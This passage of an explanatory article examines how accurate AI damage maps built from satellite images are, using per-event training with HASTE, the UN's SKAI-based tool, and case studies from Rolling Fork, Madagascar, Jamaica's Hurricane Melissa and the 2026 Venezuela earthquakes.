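Averaging raised recall and lowered specificity on both maps, and agreement between them rose slightly, to a kappa of 0.38. Averaging helps because errors in single buildings matter less. A map can be wrong about one collapsed clinic and still show that most of the street around it is in ruins. For Google's map, however, averaging found no more damaged facilities than combining the two maps would have, and it produced two more false alarms. With only seven damaged facilities, none of these differences is reliable.

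The higher recall also comes partly from marking many more facilities. Marking by area flagged about 23% of all facilities on each map, while marking by building flagged 10% on Microsoft's and 4% on Google's. The number of marked pharmacies rose from 46 to 104 on Microsoft's map and from 17 to 103 on Google's. A team inspecting them would have had far more visits to make, and there are no reference labels for pharmacies to show how many of the extra visits would have been useful. The cut-off is also relative, so the method would still mark the top quarter of cells after a mild earthquake, when most facilities in them may be fine.

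Averaging is least useful for a damaged building on an otherwise intact street. In a cell with 36 buildings, one collapsed clinic raises the damaged share by less than three percentage points, which is unlikely to move the cell into the top quarter. Isolated damage like this is common after earthquakes, as Guo and colleagues found in İslahiye.

A map averaged by area can still help an agency decide where to put a temporary clinic, because that decision depends on the state of a neighbourhood. Ramachandran and colleagues suggest using the map to find places with both heavy damage and many health facilities, then sending inspectors or asking analysts to look more closely at the images. A dialysis patient cannot use it to find out whether a particular centre is open. Even a perfect damage map would not show that, because a centre in an undamaged building may have no electricity, supplies or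 staff.

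## Training a new model for each disaster

The main practical way to deal with distribution shift is per-event training, which means fitting a model to one disaster using labels drawn on the same images it will assess. The model no longer has to generalize from one country or satellite to another, but it still has to generalize from the few labelled buildings to all the others. Local training therefore does not guarantee a good map. Microsoft and Google both trained on local labels in Türkiye, and each of their maps still missed four of the seven damaged health facilities.

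### Rolling Fork, 2023

On 24 March 2023, a tornado killed 16 people in Mississippi and did its worst damage in the town of Rolling Fork. The American Red Cross suggested using the event to test a workflow from Microsoft's AI for Good lab. A satellite took a clear picture the next day, and on 26 March the lab sent the Red Cross a map of 1,347 buildings, each with a damage figure from 0 to 100.

Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid building damage assessment workflow*, report labelling only 153 examples on the image: 34 of background, 71 of undamaged buildings and 48 of damaged ones. They used these to fine-tune a network that other researchers had trained on ordinary photographs. The whole process took under two hours per satellite scene (the image from a single satellite pass).

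The Red Cross later assessed 909 addresses in Rolling Fork on foot, and the team matched 830 of them to a building on the map. The map could therefore be checked against a ground survey as well as the image, a combination most damage maps lack. In the table, a building counts as marked if the model classified any part of it as damaged.

| Reference labels | What counts as damaged | Precision | Recall |
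|---|---|---|---|
| 250 random buildings, judged from the image | Visible damage | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 830 field records | Major damage or destroyed | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 830 field records | Destroyed | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Precision was lower against the field records, partly because the team counted minor damage in those records as undamaged. Correctly detecting a few missing shingles therefore counted as a false alarm. Some addresses may also have been matched to the wrong building.

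The last two rows together show that the map was good at finding destroyed houses but poor at finding those that were badly damaged and still standing, which the headline figures don't show. Of every 100 field records the map marked, about 86 had major damage or were destroyed, and 84 were destroyed, which leaves only two with major damage. The recall figures imply that there were about 14 records with major damage for every 100 marked, so the map found roughly 15% of them, or between 12% and 19% allowing for rounding.

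The team did not run a general model on the same image, so the study does not show how much the local labels helped. Earlier tests do not answer this either, because their results conflict. Bouchard and colleagues found that models without local training did well on American tornadoes, but Wang and colleagues found that such models did poorly on Joplin.

### Mandalay, 2025

The lab used the same approach after the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar on 28 March 2025. Clouds obscured the first satellite image of Mandalay, the country's second-largest city, but a second satellite took a usable one a few hours later. The team in Redmond, Washington, received it at about 11 p.m. on Friday, Fortune (2025) reported. It was then Saturday afternoon in Mandalay, about a day after the earthquake.

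The team built a model specifically for the city. Juan Lavista Ferres, Microsoft's chief data scientist, explained why in ABC News' *AI and satellites help aid workers respond to Myanmar earthquake damage*: "The Earth is too different, the natural disasters are too different". He said satellite images also vary too much. He also said that fires spread fairly predictably, but an earthquake affects a whole city, so it is harder to guess where people need help.

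The map showed 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and another 1,524 with 20% to 80%. As in Rolling Fork, these percentages are probably the share of each building's outline that the model classified as damaged, not a measure of how badly the structure had failed. Microsoft shared the results with aid groups, including the Red Cross, and warned that the findings needed checking on the ground. When Robinson and colleagues listed the lab's responses in 2026, they gave no accuracy figures for Mandalay.

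### HASTE's first method: labelling parts of the image

In 2026 the lab released HASTE as open-source software, so that relief analysts could train these models themselves without writing code. It offers two methods. The first closely follows the Rolling Fork workflow:

1. The analyst draws shapes on the image taken after the disaster and labels each one as background, intact building or damaged building.
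2. The software turns the shapes into labelled pixels and ignores the rest of the image during training. It also labels a strip a few metres wide around each building as background, which helps the model learn where buildings end.
3. It trains a new segmentation model on that scene alone, starting from a network trained on ordinary photographs. It does not reuse models from earlier disasters.
4. The model classifies every pixel in the scene, and the software calculates each building's damaged fraction, the share of usable pixels in its footprint that the model classified as damaged.
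5. The analyst looks at the map, adds labels where it is wrong, and trains again.

Each round takes one to two hours. To reduce false alarms, the analyst can also outline a large area that looks undamaged, without labelling each building in it. The software then trains the model to minimise

average error on the labelled pixels + average predicted probability of damage in the outlined area

The second term takes little work to supply, but if the outlined area contains a collapsed house that the analyst overlooked, training pushes the model to classify that house as undamaged. In a quick sweep, an analyst is most likely to overlook isolated damage, which is already hard for classifiers to detect.

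### HASTE's second method: labelling a few buildings

The other method uses a pretrained vision model, with no further training, to turn small patches of an image into lists of numbers called features. Buildings that look alike tend to have similar features.

1. The pretrained model computes features for the whole scene.
2. The software averages the features inside each footprint, so that each building has one list of numbers.
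3. The analyst clicks on some buildings and labels them damaged or intact. Three labels are enough to start, provided that they include both classes.
4. The software fits a logistic regression, a simple formula that converts a building's features into a probability of damage.
5. It scores the other buildings in seconds, and the analyst adds labels where the scores look wrong.

The formula is

probability of damage = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

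Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the building's features, and fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that best match the labels. A building may have about a thousand features, while the analyst may have only a few dozen labels, so many sets of weights would fit. The software therefore slightly penalizes large weights, which makes the model less likely to rely heavily on a feature that matched the labels by chance.

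Both methods need only the image taken after the disaster. Cioppa and colleagues argue that any practical system should be able to work this way, because nobody can know in advance which sensor will be available or whether an earlier image exists. But a single image cannot show whether a roofless building lost its roof in the disaster or never had one.

### How many labels are enough?

Robinson and colleagues tested the second method on xBD by training a separate classifier for each disaster and scoring it on scenes left out of training. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen damaged building a higher score than a randomly chosen intact one, counting ties as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the average ROC-AUC across disasters for different shares of the available training labels.

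| Model | 1% of labels | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIKS (random image filters) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | not tested |
| DINOv2, small version | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 | not tested |
| DINOv3, trained on satellite images | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | not tested |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned in full | 0.77 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.88 |

With 1% of the labels, the best features reached 0.84, while a conventional network fine-tuned on the same share reached 0.77. With 10%, the features outperformed the network trained on every label. Robinson and colleagues describe 1% as a few dozen buildings per disaster, but the average was probably over a hundred, because xBD has more than 21,000 classified buildings per disaster.

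Some of the gain may come from fitting each disaster separately rather than from the pretrained features, because each disaster had its own logistic regression while all of them shared one fine-tuned network. The results also overstate how well HASTE performs with its default settings. Its default features, MOSAIKS, are quick to compute but scored only 0.70 with 1% of the labels, below the fine-tuned network. The experiments summarised each building's features in more detail than the simple average described above.

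ROC-AUC does not depend on the damage rate or on a threshold, so an agency cannot tell from a score of 0.84 what precision or recall to expect. The experiment also does not measure the accuracy of the lab's recent maps, because the responses to Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica and Cyclone Gezani in Madagascar used the first method, which the team has not yet benchmarked in the same way.

Other experiments suggest that local labels do little good below some minimum number. When Wang and colleagues cut the labels used for ordinary training from 100 to 50 for each of the 2025 Los Angeles fires, F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in the Eaton Fire and from 0.81 to 0.41 in the Palisades Fire.

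The mix of labels also affects accuracy. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on equal numbers of damaged and undamaged buildings from the Eaton Fire, where only 14% of buildings were damaged. With 50 of each, recall was 0.98 but precision was only 0.64. One likely reason is that the balanced labels made damage look far more common than it was. An analyst who labels equal numbers of damaged and intact buildings could easily end up with too many false alarms. The researchers' own method, PUMA, uses labelled damaged buildings and a random set of unlabelled ones, and it reached a precision of 0.89 with almost the same recall.

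The benefit of also training a local model on past disasters is less clear. Wang and colleagues added xBD training to ImbPU, an existing method that learns from labelled damaged buildings and unlabelled buildings. F1 rose from 0.85 to 0.86 on the Joplin tornado and from 0.47 to 0.51 on the volcanic eruption in Hawaii, and stayed at 0.53 on the Santa Rosa wildfire. Their own method, PANDA, is designed to combine knowledge from past disasters with new labels, and it beat every method that used local labels alone. Past disasters can therefore help, but starting from an old damage model adds little by itself.

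General pretraining seems to matter more. When Zhao and colleagues mapped Hurricane Florence with PUMA, the F1 score was 0.80 for a model trained from scratch and 0.93 for one pretrained on satellite images. A model pretrained on ordinary internet pictures did equally well. This supports HASTE's approach of starting from a general vision model for each disaster.

### Estimating the number of damaged buildings

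Counting the damage marked on a map gives a poor estimate of the total unless the false alarms happen to cancel out the misses. HASTE corrects the count with a validation sample. The hypothetical example below uses a standard formula to show how such a correction can work.

Suppose a map of 2,000 buildings marks 500 as damaged. Analysts then check 100 marked and 100 unmarked buildings, chosen at random.

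| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings on the map | 500 | 1,500 |
| Buildings checked | 100 | 100 |
| Found to be damaged | 80 | 10 |
| Estimated damaged buildings in the group | 400 | 150 |

The estimated total is 400 + 150 = 550, so the map's count of 500 was too low. Precision is 80%, and recall is 400 ÷ 550, or 73%.

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The variance, which measures this uncertainty, is for each group

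N² × [p(1 − p) ÷ n] × (1 − n ÷ N)

where N is the number of buildings in the group, n the number checked, and p the share of those found to be damaged. The last bracket is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the uncertainty as analysts check more of the group, and it reaches zero when they have checked every building. The variance is 320 for the marked group and 1,890 for the unmarked one, or 2,210 in all. The square root is 47, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 92. The 95% interval therefore runs from 458 to 642 damaged buildings.

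Most of the uncertainty comes from buildings the map did not mark, because each missed building in the sample represents 15 on the map. If the proportions stayed the same, checking another 200 unmarked buildings would cut the margin from 92 to about 57. Checking another 200 marked buildings, which an analyst would naturally want to inspect, would cut it only to about 86.

### What local labels cannot correct

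The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for damage that labellers miss in the image. If they overlooked a fifth of the damaged buildings in the example, the true total would be nearer 690, well outside the interval. More labels from the same image would narrow the interval but not correct this error. The same problem affects research scores. The reference labels that Zhao and colleagues used for the Los Angeles fires began as Microsoft's own damage maps. Two teams of experts corrected them and removed any building whose condition remained unclear, so the scores excluded the hardest cases.

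Missing footprints cause a separate error. HASTE's first method can show damaged pixels where no footprint exists, but neither method counts that house among the damaged buildings. The validation sample does not correct this if analysts draw it from the same list of footprints. Software can outline buildings on an older image, with some loss of accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues replaced xBD's outlines with automatic ones for a hurricane, a tornado and a wildfire, F1 fell from 0.93–0.96 to 0.80–0.82.

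The first method needs a separate model for each satellite scene, and the response to the 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela involved five scenes. At one to two hours a round, one analyst doing three rounds on each scene would need 15 to 30 hours, plus time for validation. HASTE's developers want the software to suggest which buildings to label next. In their early experiments, spreading the first labels across buildings with different features worked better than choosing buildings at random.

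### Repair or disagreement in Toamasina?

Cyclone Gezani struck near Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, on 10 February 2026, according to UNDP's *Cyclones Devastated Madagascar’s Poorest Communities, New Satellite Analysis Reveals*. Microsoft's lab mapped the city from an image taken on 15 February and parts of it again from one taken on 29 March. Robinson and colleagues give the following estimates for buildings larger than 50 square metres. The last row is calculated from their figures.

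| | 15 February | 29 March |
|---|---|---|
| Image supplier and area | Airbus, 90 km² | Vantor, 40 km² |
| Recall | 97% | 83% |
| Precision | 79% | 87% |
| Estimated damaged buildings | 23,000 (55%) | 13,000 (43%) |
| Share of buildings the map marked | about 68% | about 41% |

The fall from 23,000 to 13,000 is little evidence of recovery, because the second image covered less than half the area. But when the lab compared buildings visible on both dates, many that the first map had marked as damaged were not marked on the second. Robinson and colleagues suggest that repairs, debris clearance, changes in what the images showed, or disagreement between the two models may explain the difference.

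The published error rates give a rough idea of how much disagreement to expect. The last row is calculated from the others: precision times the number of marked buildings equals recall times the number of damaged ones, since both products equal the number of correctly marked buildings. The marked share fell by about 27 percentage points, but the estimated damage rate fell by only 12, so different error rates account for more than half of the apparent improvement.

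If nobody repaired anything and the two models made their mistakes independently, these error rates would leave about a third of the buildings marked in February unmarked in March. Some would be intact buildings that the first model had wrongly marked, and others would be damaged buildings that the second model missed. The real share could be lower, because two models often make mistakes on the same buildings. But an agency that counted every building that lost its mark as a repaired home could badly overestimate the city's recovery.

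Outside figures are inconclusive. ClickOrlando's *Cyclone Gezani leaves 36 dead and thousands of homes destroyed in Madagascar* (2026) reported that the president said the cyclone had damaged or destroyed 75% of the city. The lab's figure was 55%, but it left out buildings of 50 square metres or less, which probably include many of the weakest houses. MapAction, a charity that supports relief agencies, made a graded damage map, *Madagascar* (2026), using an image from the same day as the lab's first map, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two.

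Robinson and colleagues say that distinguishing repairs from disagreement between the two assessments would require precisely aligned images and validated error rates for both dates. Even then, a tarpaulin over a broken roof could look like a repair. Visiting a random sample of the buildings whose status changed would give an estimate of how many had sound roofs again.

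## Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica, 2025

Hurricane Melissa struck south-western Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of about 295 kilometres an hour, according to GFDRR, the World Bank's disaster-risk facility. It was the strongest storm on record to hit the country, and it killed 45 people. Microsoft's lab mapped the damage with HASTE, training a separate model for each scene. The UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT), which supplies damage maps to humanitarian agencies, used a tool built around Google's SKAI model. UNOSAT published scores for how closely its AI maps matched maps made by hand. Microsoft's lab published error rates for separate areas, which are much more useful to someone deciding which buildings to visit.

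### The UN Satellite Centre's tool

UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, leads the DISHA initiative, which developed the tool with Google Research and UNOSAT. UNOSAT began using it operationally in late 2025, and Melissa was one of its first large disasters. The team processed dozens of satellite images covering 3,776 square kilometres and gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. The tool works as follows:

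1. An analyst describes the disaster, uploads images from before and after it, and outlines the area to assess.
2. Google's Open Buildings model finds the buildings in the images.
3. SKAI gives each building a damage score without any further training, and the tool selects a sample of buildings for people to check.
4. If the analyst wants a better map, they label a sample of buildings and fine-tune SKAI on the labels.

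Step 4 is optional, which is the main difference from HASTE. An agency that skips it can have a first map before anyone labels a building, but the map's accuracy then depends on how well SKAI transfers from past disasters. UN Global Pulse does not state whether analysts fine-tuned the model for Jamaica, so readers cannot tell from its published scores how well the tool works without local labels.

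Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe an earlier version, in which a UNOSAT analyst checked the output and corrected any errors before release. They compared that version with manual assessments of nine emergencies, including the 2023 earthquakes in Syria and floods in Rwanda. On average, the team could cover seven times the area and get a first indication of the damage in a sixth of the time, or less than a day. But accuracy reached 0.75 only when analysts supplied a large sample with enough damaged buildings. The best models needed at least 500 examples of each class, and some areas mapped by UNOSAT have fewer damaged buildings than that.

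### Using the maps to plan debris clearance

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) used the damage maps to estimate how much debris the storm had left and where it lay. This took days instead of weeks, and the prime minister cited the analysis in a briefing to Parliament. UNDP's *More than 4.8 million tonnes of debris left by Hurricane Melissa* (2025) estimates 2.1 million tonnes of building debris, 1.3 million of vegetation and 1.4 million of personal property, together enough to fill about 480,000 trucks.

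Debris planning tolerates many errors in individual buildings. If a map marks one house as destroyed when the house next door collapsed, the trucks still go to the right street. A map that misses half the damage in every district can also rank the districts correctly by damage, though it would halve the estimated tonnage of building debris. UNDP called its figures minimum estimates and expected them to rise as more assessments came in.

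### What a similarity score of 0.91 means

UN Global Pulse reports that the AI assessments scored between 0.84 and 0.94 for similarity to manual ones, with a score of 0.91 for the parish of St. Elizabeth. The organization calls the measure r² and describes it as 0 when two maps are "fully distinct" and 1 when they are identical. Scores above 0.8 count as good enough for operational use.

The published explanation says that the two datasets "can be correlated", so the score is most likely a squared correlation. The accompanying maps show the density of damage, with darker colours where damage is more concentrated. UN Global Pulse gives neither the formula nor the size of the areas compared, so nobody outside the team can reproduce the score. The usual formula is

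r² = [Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)]² ÷ [Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is the amount of damage on the manual map in each area, y is the amount on the AI map, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Identical maps score 1, but so do any two maps whose figures rise and fall together in a straight line. Halving every y divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction by four, so the score does not change.

The table shows two imaginary maps of four areas of one square kilometre each. Map A finds exactly half the damaged buildings in each area and marks no undamaged ones. Map B marks every second building without using the images.

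| Area | Buildings | Damaged on the manual map | Marked on map A | Marked on map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet | 20 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| Village | 100 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Small town | 400 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Town centre | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Squared correlation with the manual map | | | 1.00 | 0.997 |

Map A gets a perfect score although it misses 521 of 1,042 damaged buildings. Map B scores almost as high because a town has more buildings than a hamlet and usually more damaged ones, so a high score can partly reflect where the buildings are.

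Another statistic, the coefficient of determination, is also often written R². It subtracts a penalty for the difference between the two figures in each area:

R² = 1 − Σ(x − y)² ÷ Σ(x − x̄)²

On this measure map A scores only 0.58, but map B still scores 0.90. Comparing the percentage of buildings damaged in each area would reveal map B's errors, because it marks 50% of buildings as damaged in every area, while the true figure varies from 30% to 60%. But a map could have the right percentage in every area and still mark the wrong houses. The result also depends on the size of the areas, because errors in individual buildings tend to cancel out over larger ones.

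A score of 0.91 is good evidence that the AI and manual maps of Jamaica showed the heaviest damage in broadly the same places, which is what a debris planner needs. The score does not measure recall or precision, so search teams and repair programmes cannot use it to work out how many damaged homes the AI map missed.

The manual maps are also an imperfect standard. The St. Elizabeth comparison used maps made by analysts at UNOSAT and Copernicus. UN Global Pulse says it allowed for the fact that SKAI mainly detects severe damage and destruction, but does not explain how. The method could matter a great deal, because in a Copernicus assessment cited by GFDRR, 2,602 of 3,902 affected dwellings (67%) were only "possibly damaged".

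UNOSAT's analysts also worked from images. Their *Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish* (2025) counts 314 destroyed and 1,183 damaged buildings in a satellite image taken the day after landfall. *Building Damage Assessment in White House Village, Whitehouse District* (2025), which covers another badly hit community, counts 715 destroyed and 1,160 damaged buildings in aerial images. UNOSAT labelled both maps preliminary and not yet validated in the field. Like HASTE's validation samples, the maps cannot show damage hidden from above.

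### Microsoft's error rates by area

Microsoft's lab assessed about 2,300 square kilometres in four areas. It used satellite images for Black River and Montego Bay and aerial images for the parishes of St. Elizabeth and Westmoreland. Robinson and colleagues published recall and precision for three of them:

| Area | Recall | Precision | Missed, per 100 damaged buildings | Intact, per 100 marked buildings | Marked, per 100 damaged buildings |
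|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 96% | 82% | 4 | 18 | 117 |
| Montego Bay | 86% | 71% | 14 | 29 | 121 |
| St. Elizabeth | 76% | 91% | 24 | 9 | 84 |

The last column, recall divided by precision, shows that counting marked buildings would overstate visible damage in Black River and Montego Bay and understate it in St. Elizabeth. An inspection team would have made the most wasted trips in Montego Bay, where nearly three marks in ten were wrong. In St. Elizabeth, it could have trusted most of the marks but would have missed about a quarter of the damaged buildings.

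The difference between the areas looks like the effect of a stricter threshold in St. Elizabeth, where the model made fewer false detections but missed more damage. It could also come from the images, labels or buildings, since each area had its own. A single average for Jamaica would have hidden the difference. Robinson and colleagues give no error rates for Westmoreland, where they estimated 21,000 damaged buildings.

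The lab used the validation samples to correct its totals. It estimated 31,000 damaged buildings in Black River (95% confidence interval 26,000 to 37,000), 18,000 in Montego Bay (15,000 to 20,000), and 20,000 in St. Elizabeth. Adding the totals could count some buildings twice, because the town of Black River is in St. Elizabeth.

About a week after the storm, Direct Relief (2025), a medical aid charity, used Microsoft's application to estimate that 76% of structures in the Black River area were damaged. Microsoft's corrected estimate was 62%. With 117 buildings marked for every 100 damaged, the uncorrected map would have marked about 73% of structures, so false marks could explain most of the gap. Direct Relief warned that its figure was difficult to confirm because it included areas under cloud. It also expected the true damage to be higher, since the application detects only visible roof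 damage. A map can make both kinds of error, marking some undamaged roofs as damaged and missing flooded rooms beneath others.

GFDRR cites MapAction's estimates that 66% of buildings in Black River and 24% in Montego Bay were damaged. The Black River figure is close to Microsoft's 62%, but the Montego Bay figure is about half of Microsoft's 49%. The two organisations may have drawn different boundaries. Microsoft's Black River area contained 110,000 building footprints, about twice the number of homes in all of St. Elizabeth, so it must have extended far beyond the town.

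### Buildings hidden by cloud

Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in Black River and 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay. Microsoft marked these buildings as unknown. The 96% recall in Black River applies only to the 41% of buildings visible to the satellite.

An "unknown" mark means the image contains no usable evidence about the building, which may be intact, roofless or gone. The best guess comes from the nearest visible buildings, and it becomes less reliable the farther away they are. A relief agency therefore has reason to look for other evidence.

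Someone can easily lose this information by accident. If an analyst filters the map to show only damaged buildings, the unknown ones disappear along with the intact ones, and a village under cloud looks the same as a village that escaped the storm. If hidden buildings were damaged as often as visible ones, then

share of all damaged buildings found = recall × share of buildings visible

In Black River this is 0.96 × 0.41, or about 39%. In Montego Bay it is 0.86 × 0.72, or about 62%. A user who read "unknown" as "undamaged" would miss about six in ten damaged buildings in Black River, rather than one in 25. The real figure could be better or worse, because nobody knows whether the storm did as much damage under the cloud as elsewhere.

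It is also unclear which buildings the Black River total covers. Robinson and colleagues describe 31,000 damaged buildings as 62% of those large enough to assess, which implies about 50,000 such buildings. But only about 45,000 footprints of any size were free of cloud. The lab may have applied the damage rate from the visible buildings to some of the hidden ones. If so, the interval of 26,000 to 37,000 depends on the two groups having similar damage, and its width does not include the risk that they differed.

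Aircraft, drones and radar can fill some of the gaps. Drone News Africa's *When Jamaica called* (2026) describes how Jamaica Flying Labs, a local nonprofit, coordinated the national drone response and photographed 320 communities, usually with about five teams in the field. An area three kilometres by three kilometres could produce 10,000 images, and connections in the west were so poor that teams drove hard drives to Kingston to upload the images. So a building could remain "unknown" for some time even after a drone had flown over it.

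Radar let the government assess far more buildings. In early November, the prime minister reported that 116,000 out of 428,000 buildings were severely damaged (Jamaica Observer, *Over 116,000 buildings severely damaged by Hurricane Melissa*, 2025). Nine days later, the disaster agency had used radar to assess 960,000 buildings (Barrett, *About 146,000 buildings sustained major damage from Hurricane Melissa*, 2025). The number with major or severe damage rose to 146,000, but the share fell from 27% to 15%, probably because the wider count included more places that the storm had barely damaged.

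The agency's director general gave the radar results an "88 per cent rate of confidence" without explaining the term. If it meant the share of buildings correctly classified as having or not having major damage, a map showing no major damage anywhere would have scored about 85%.

### Houses smaller than 50 square metres

Microsoft's damage totals for Black River and Montego Bay leave out buildings of 50 square metres or less, such as a house measuring seven metres by seven. An agency therefore cannot use the totals to work out how many small homes need repair.

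The omission probably matters most in poorer communities. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Assessment of the Effects and Impacts of Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* found that houses with wooden walls and metal roofs were much more vulnerable to the wind than concrete ones. Most of the weakest houses were in informal settlements and rural fishing and farming communities. Wooden houses with metal roofs made up 57% of homes in Westmoreland but only about 9% in St. Elizabeth. The assessment does not give their sizes, so we cannot calculate how many fell below Microsoft's limit.

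The bank's own analysis of Copernicus maps used buildings between 40 and 250 square metres. A house of 45 square metres could therefore count in one damage total and not the other, even if both organisations agreed it had lost its roof.

### The government's household survey

Assessors from Jamaica's labour ministry visited homes and used an electronic form to record damage, photographs and a GPS position. Jamaica Observer (2025) reported 49,635 completed assessments by mid-December. By then, about 3,000 people whom the assessors had missed had reported their own damage. Radio Jamaica News later gave an estimate that the country needed 150,000 assessments. *Hurricane Melissa damage assessment completed; 100,000 properties evaluated* (Small, 2026) reports that the ministry finished in March 2026 with 100,000.

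Eligibility for a repair grant depended on the survey, not the AI maps. The Office of the Prime Minister's *Official Damage Assessment Required for Hurricane Melissa Housing Repair or Reconstruction Assistance* (2025) limited grants to homes that the ministry had formally assessed. A house missing from Microsoft's map could still qualify if an assessor reached it.

The Inter-American Development Bank published results for the first 86,616 households. Assessors classed 16% of homes as destroyed, 36% as having major damage and another 36% as having minor damage. The table compares the results for two parishes with Microsoft's estimates and with early International Organization for Migration (IOM) figures that GFDRR cites.

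| | St. Elizabeth | Westmoreland |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: damaged buildings in the area photographed | 20,000 | 21,000 |
| IOM: homes damaged or destroyed | over 30,000 | nearly 26,000 |
| Household survey: minor damage or worse | 14,352 | 18,755 |
| Household survey: destroyed | 2,394 | 6,421 |

The survey found more damaged homes in Westmoreland than in St. Elizabeth, and nearly three times as many destroyed. IOM's estimates ranked the parishes in the opposite order, and Microsoft's put them almost level. GFDRR's early financial estimate, based largely on models of the storm and the buildings, also put housing damage higher in St. Elizabeth, at about $1.0 billion, than in Westmoreland, at about $0.7 billion. An agency dividing housing aid between the two parishes would have divided it differently depending on whether it used the early estimates or the survey.

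Westmoreland's wooden houses may explain its higher number of destroyed homes, but the survey was incomplete, and assessors may have covered Westmoreland more fully. Microsoft's map did not separate levels of damage, so a house that had lost part of its roof counted the same as one that was destroyed. Microsoft also counted buildings of all kinds, including shops and churches, while the ministry counted households, and several households can share a building.

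Recall and precision therefore cannot be calculated from these totals for either AI map. Someone could calculate them from the survey's GPS positions by matching each household to a building on the map and allowing for repairs made before the assessor arrived. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It would be most useful for finding damage the maps missed, including damage under intact roofs. It would reveal less about false alarms, because only 2% of the assessed households had no damage, and a marked building with no survey record might be undamaged or might never have been reached by the assessors.

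## The 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela and Colombia

On 24 June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart. The official death toll had reached 4,930 by 17 July, according to the World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026). Several teams mapped the damage from satellite images within days, but their totals differed widely.

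In mid-July, the government counted 856 affected buildings, 190 of them collapsed. ESA's *How Sentinel-1 measured movement of Venezuela quakes* reports that Copernicus counted more than 3,000 damaged buildings. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek, who map damage with radar, produced the highest figure. Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* reports their estimate of about 58,870 buildings "likely damaged or destroyed" across the region. NASA, which released the estimate, called it preliminary and not yet validated, according to CNN Chile's *Unos 59.000 edificios resultaron afectados por los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026).

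These totals cover different areas and kinds of damage. The official count may include only buildings that somebody had inspected, and an apartment tower counts as one building however many families lived there. The World Bank cites an estimate that the country needed 25,000 new homes.

### The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's map

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT), a charity that organises volunteer mapping, released a damage map on 28 June and revised it on 2 July. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, the page that accompanies the data, describes these steps:

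1. HOT's AI mapping service, fAIr, outlines the buildings on an image taken before the earthquakes.
2. A damage classifier compares that image with one taken afterwards and grades each building as undamaged, minor, major or destroyed.
3. Software lays a grid of hexagonal cells over the town and records which AI maps show damage in each cell. Microsoft's HASTE map is the other source where it is available.
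4. Volunteers look at the flagged cells.

The classifier uses DINOv3, a general vision model from the same family that did well in HASTE's experiments. HOT left DINOv3 unchanged and trained only the part that turns its features into damage levels. The only damage data HOT lists for this training is xBD, which includes just one earthquake, in Mexico City. The map's accuracy depended on how well a model trained mostly on hurricanes, fires and floods transferred to Venezuelan apartment blocks and hillside houses. Guo and colleagues found that other classifiers trained on xBD failed to recognise most of the destroyed buildings in İslahiye.

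The table gives HOT's counts from 2 July. The percentages and totals are calculated from them.

| Area | Buildings | Marked at any level | Major or destroyed | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 13,827 (8.8%) | 1,753 (1.1%) | 246 (0.2%) |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 3,244 (17.6%) | 564 (3.1%) | 140 (0.8%) |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 3,063 (12.5%) | 851 (3.5%) | 285 (1.2%) |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 434 (8.1%) | 123 (2.3%) | 59 (1.1%) |
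| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 519 (21.3%) | 106 (4.3%) | 16 (0.7%) |
| Morón | 12,369 | 982 (7.9%) | 263 (2.1%) | 75 (0.6%) |
| Total | 220,350 | 22,069 (10.0%) | 3,660 (1.7%) | 821 (0.4%) |

More than four fifths of the marks are for minor damage, which is especially hard to distinguish from other levels with a classifier. An agency that counted every mark would report six times as many damaged buildings as one that counted only major damage and destruction.

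The choice of damage level also changes how the towns rank. ESA reports that Copernicus considered Caraballeda one of the most seriously damaged places. On HOT's map it comes fifth of the six areas by the share of buildings marked at any level, but second by the share destroyed. HOT assessed Caraballeda from images with pixels of about 0.5 metres, and Naiguatá, which has the highest share of marked buildings, from images with pixels of about 0.33 metres. It is impossible to tell from the counts how much of the difference between the towns is due to image resolution rather than damage.

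None of the six areas is in Yaracuy, the state where the earthquakes began. The World Bank estimates that Yaracuy lost 4.6% of the value of its buildings and infrastructure, against about 2% in the Distrito Capital, the federal district that covers part of Caracas. HOT could assess only places with images from both before and after the earthquakes. In the forum thread *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, a volunteer listed 46 priority places that damage assessments seemed to have missed. Like a house under cloud, a town outside the mapped areas has no marks because it was not assessed, and a user can just as easily mistake it for undamaged.

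### Microsoft's separate count

Microsoft's lab used HASTE to map the coast of La Guaira state, including the towns of Catia La Mar, La Guaira and Caraballeda. Robinson and colleagues report that five satellite scenes covered about 210 square kilometres and 72,000 buildings. Cloud hid 3,000 of the buildings. The map marked 8,400 of the remaining buildings (12%) as damaged.

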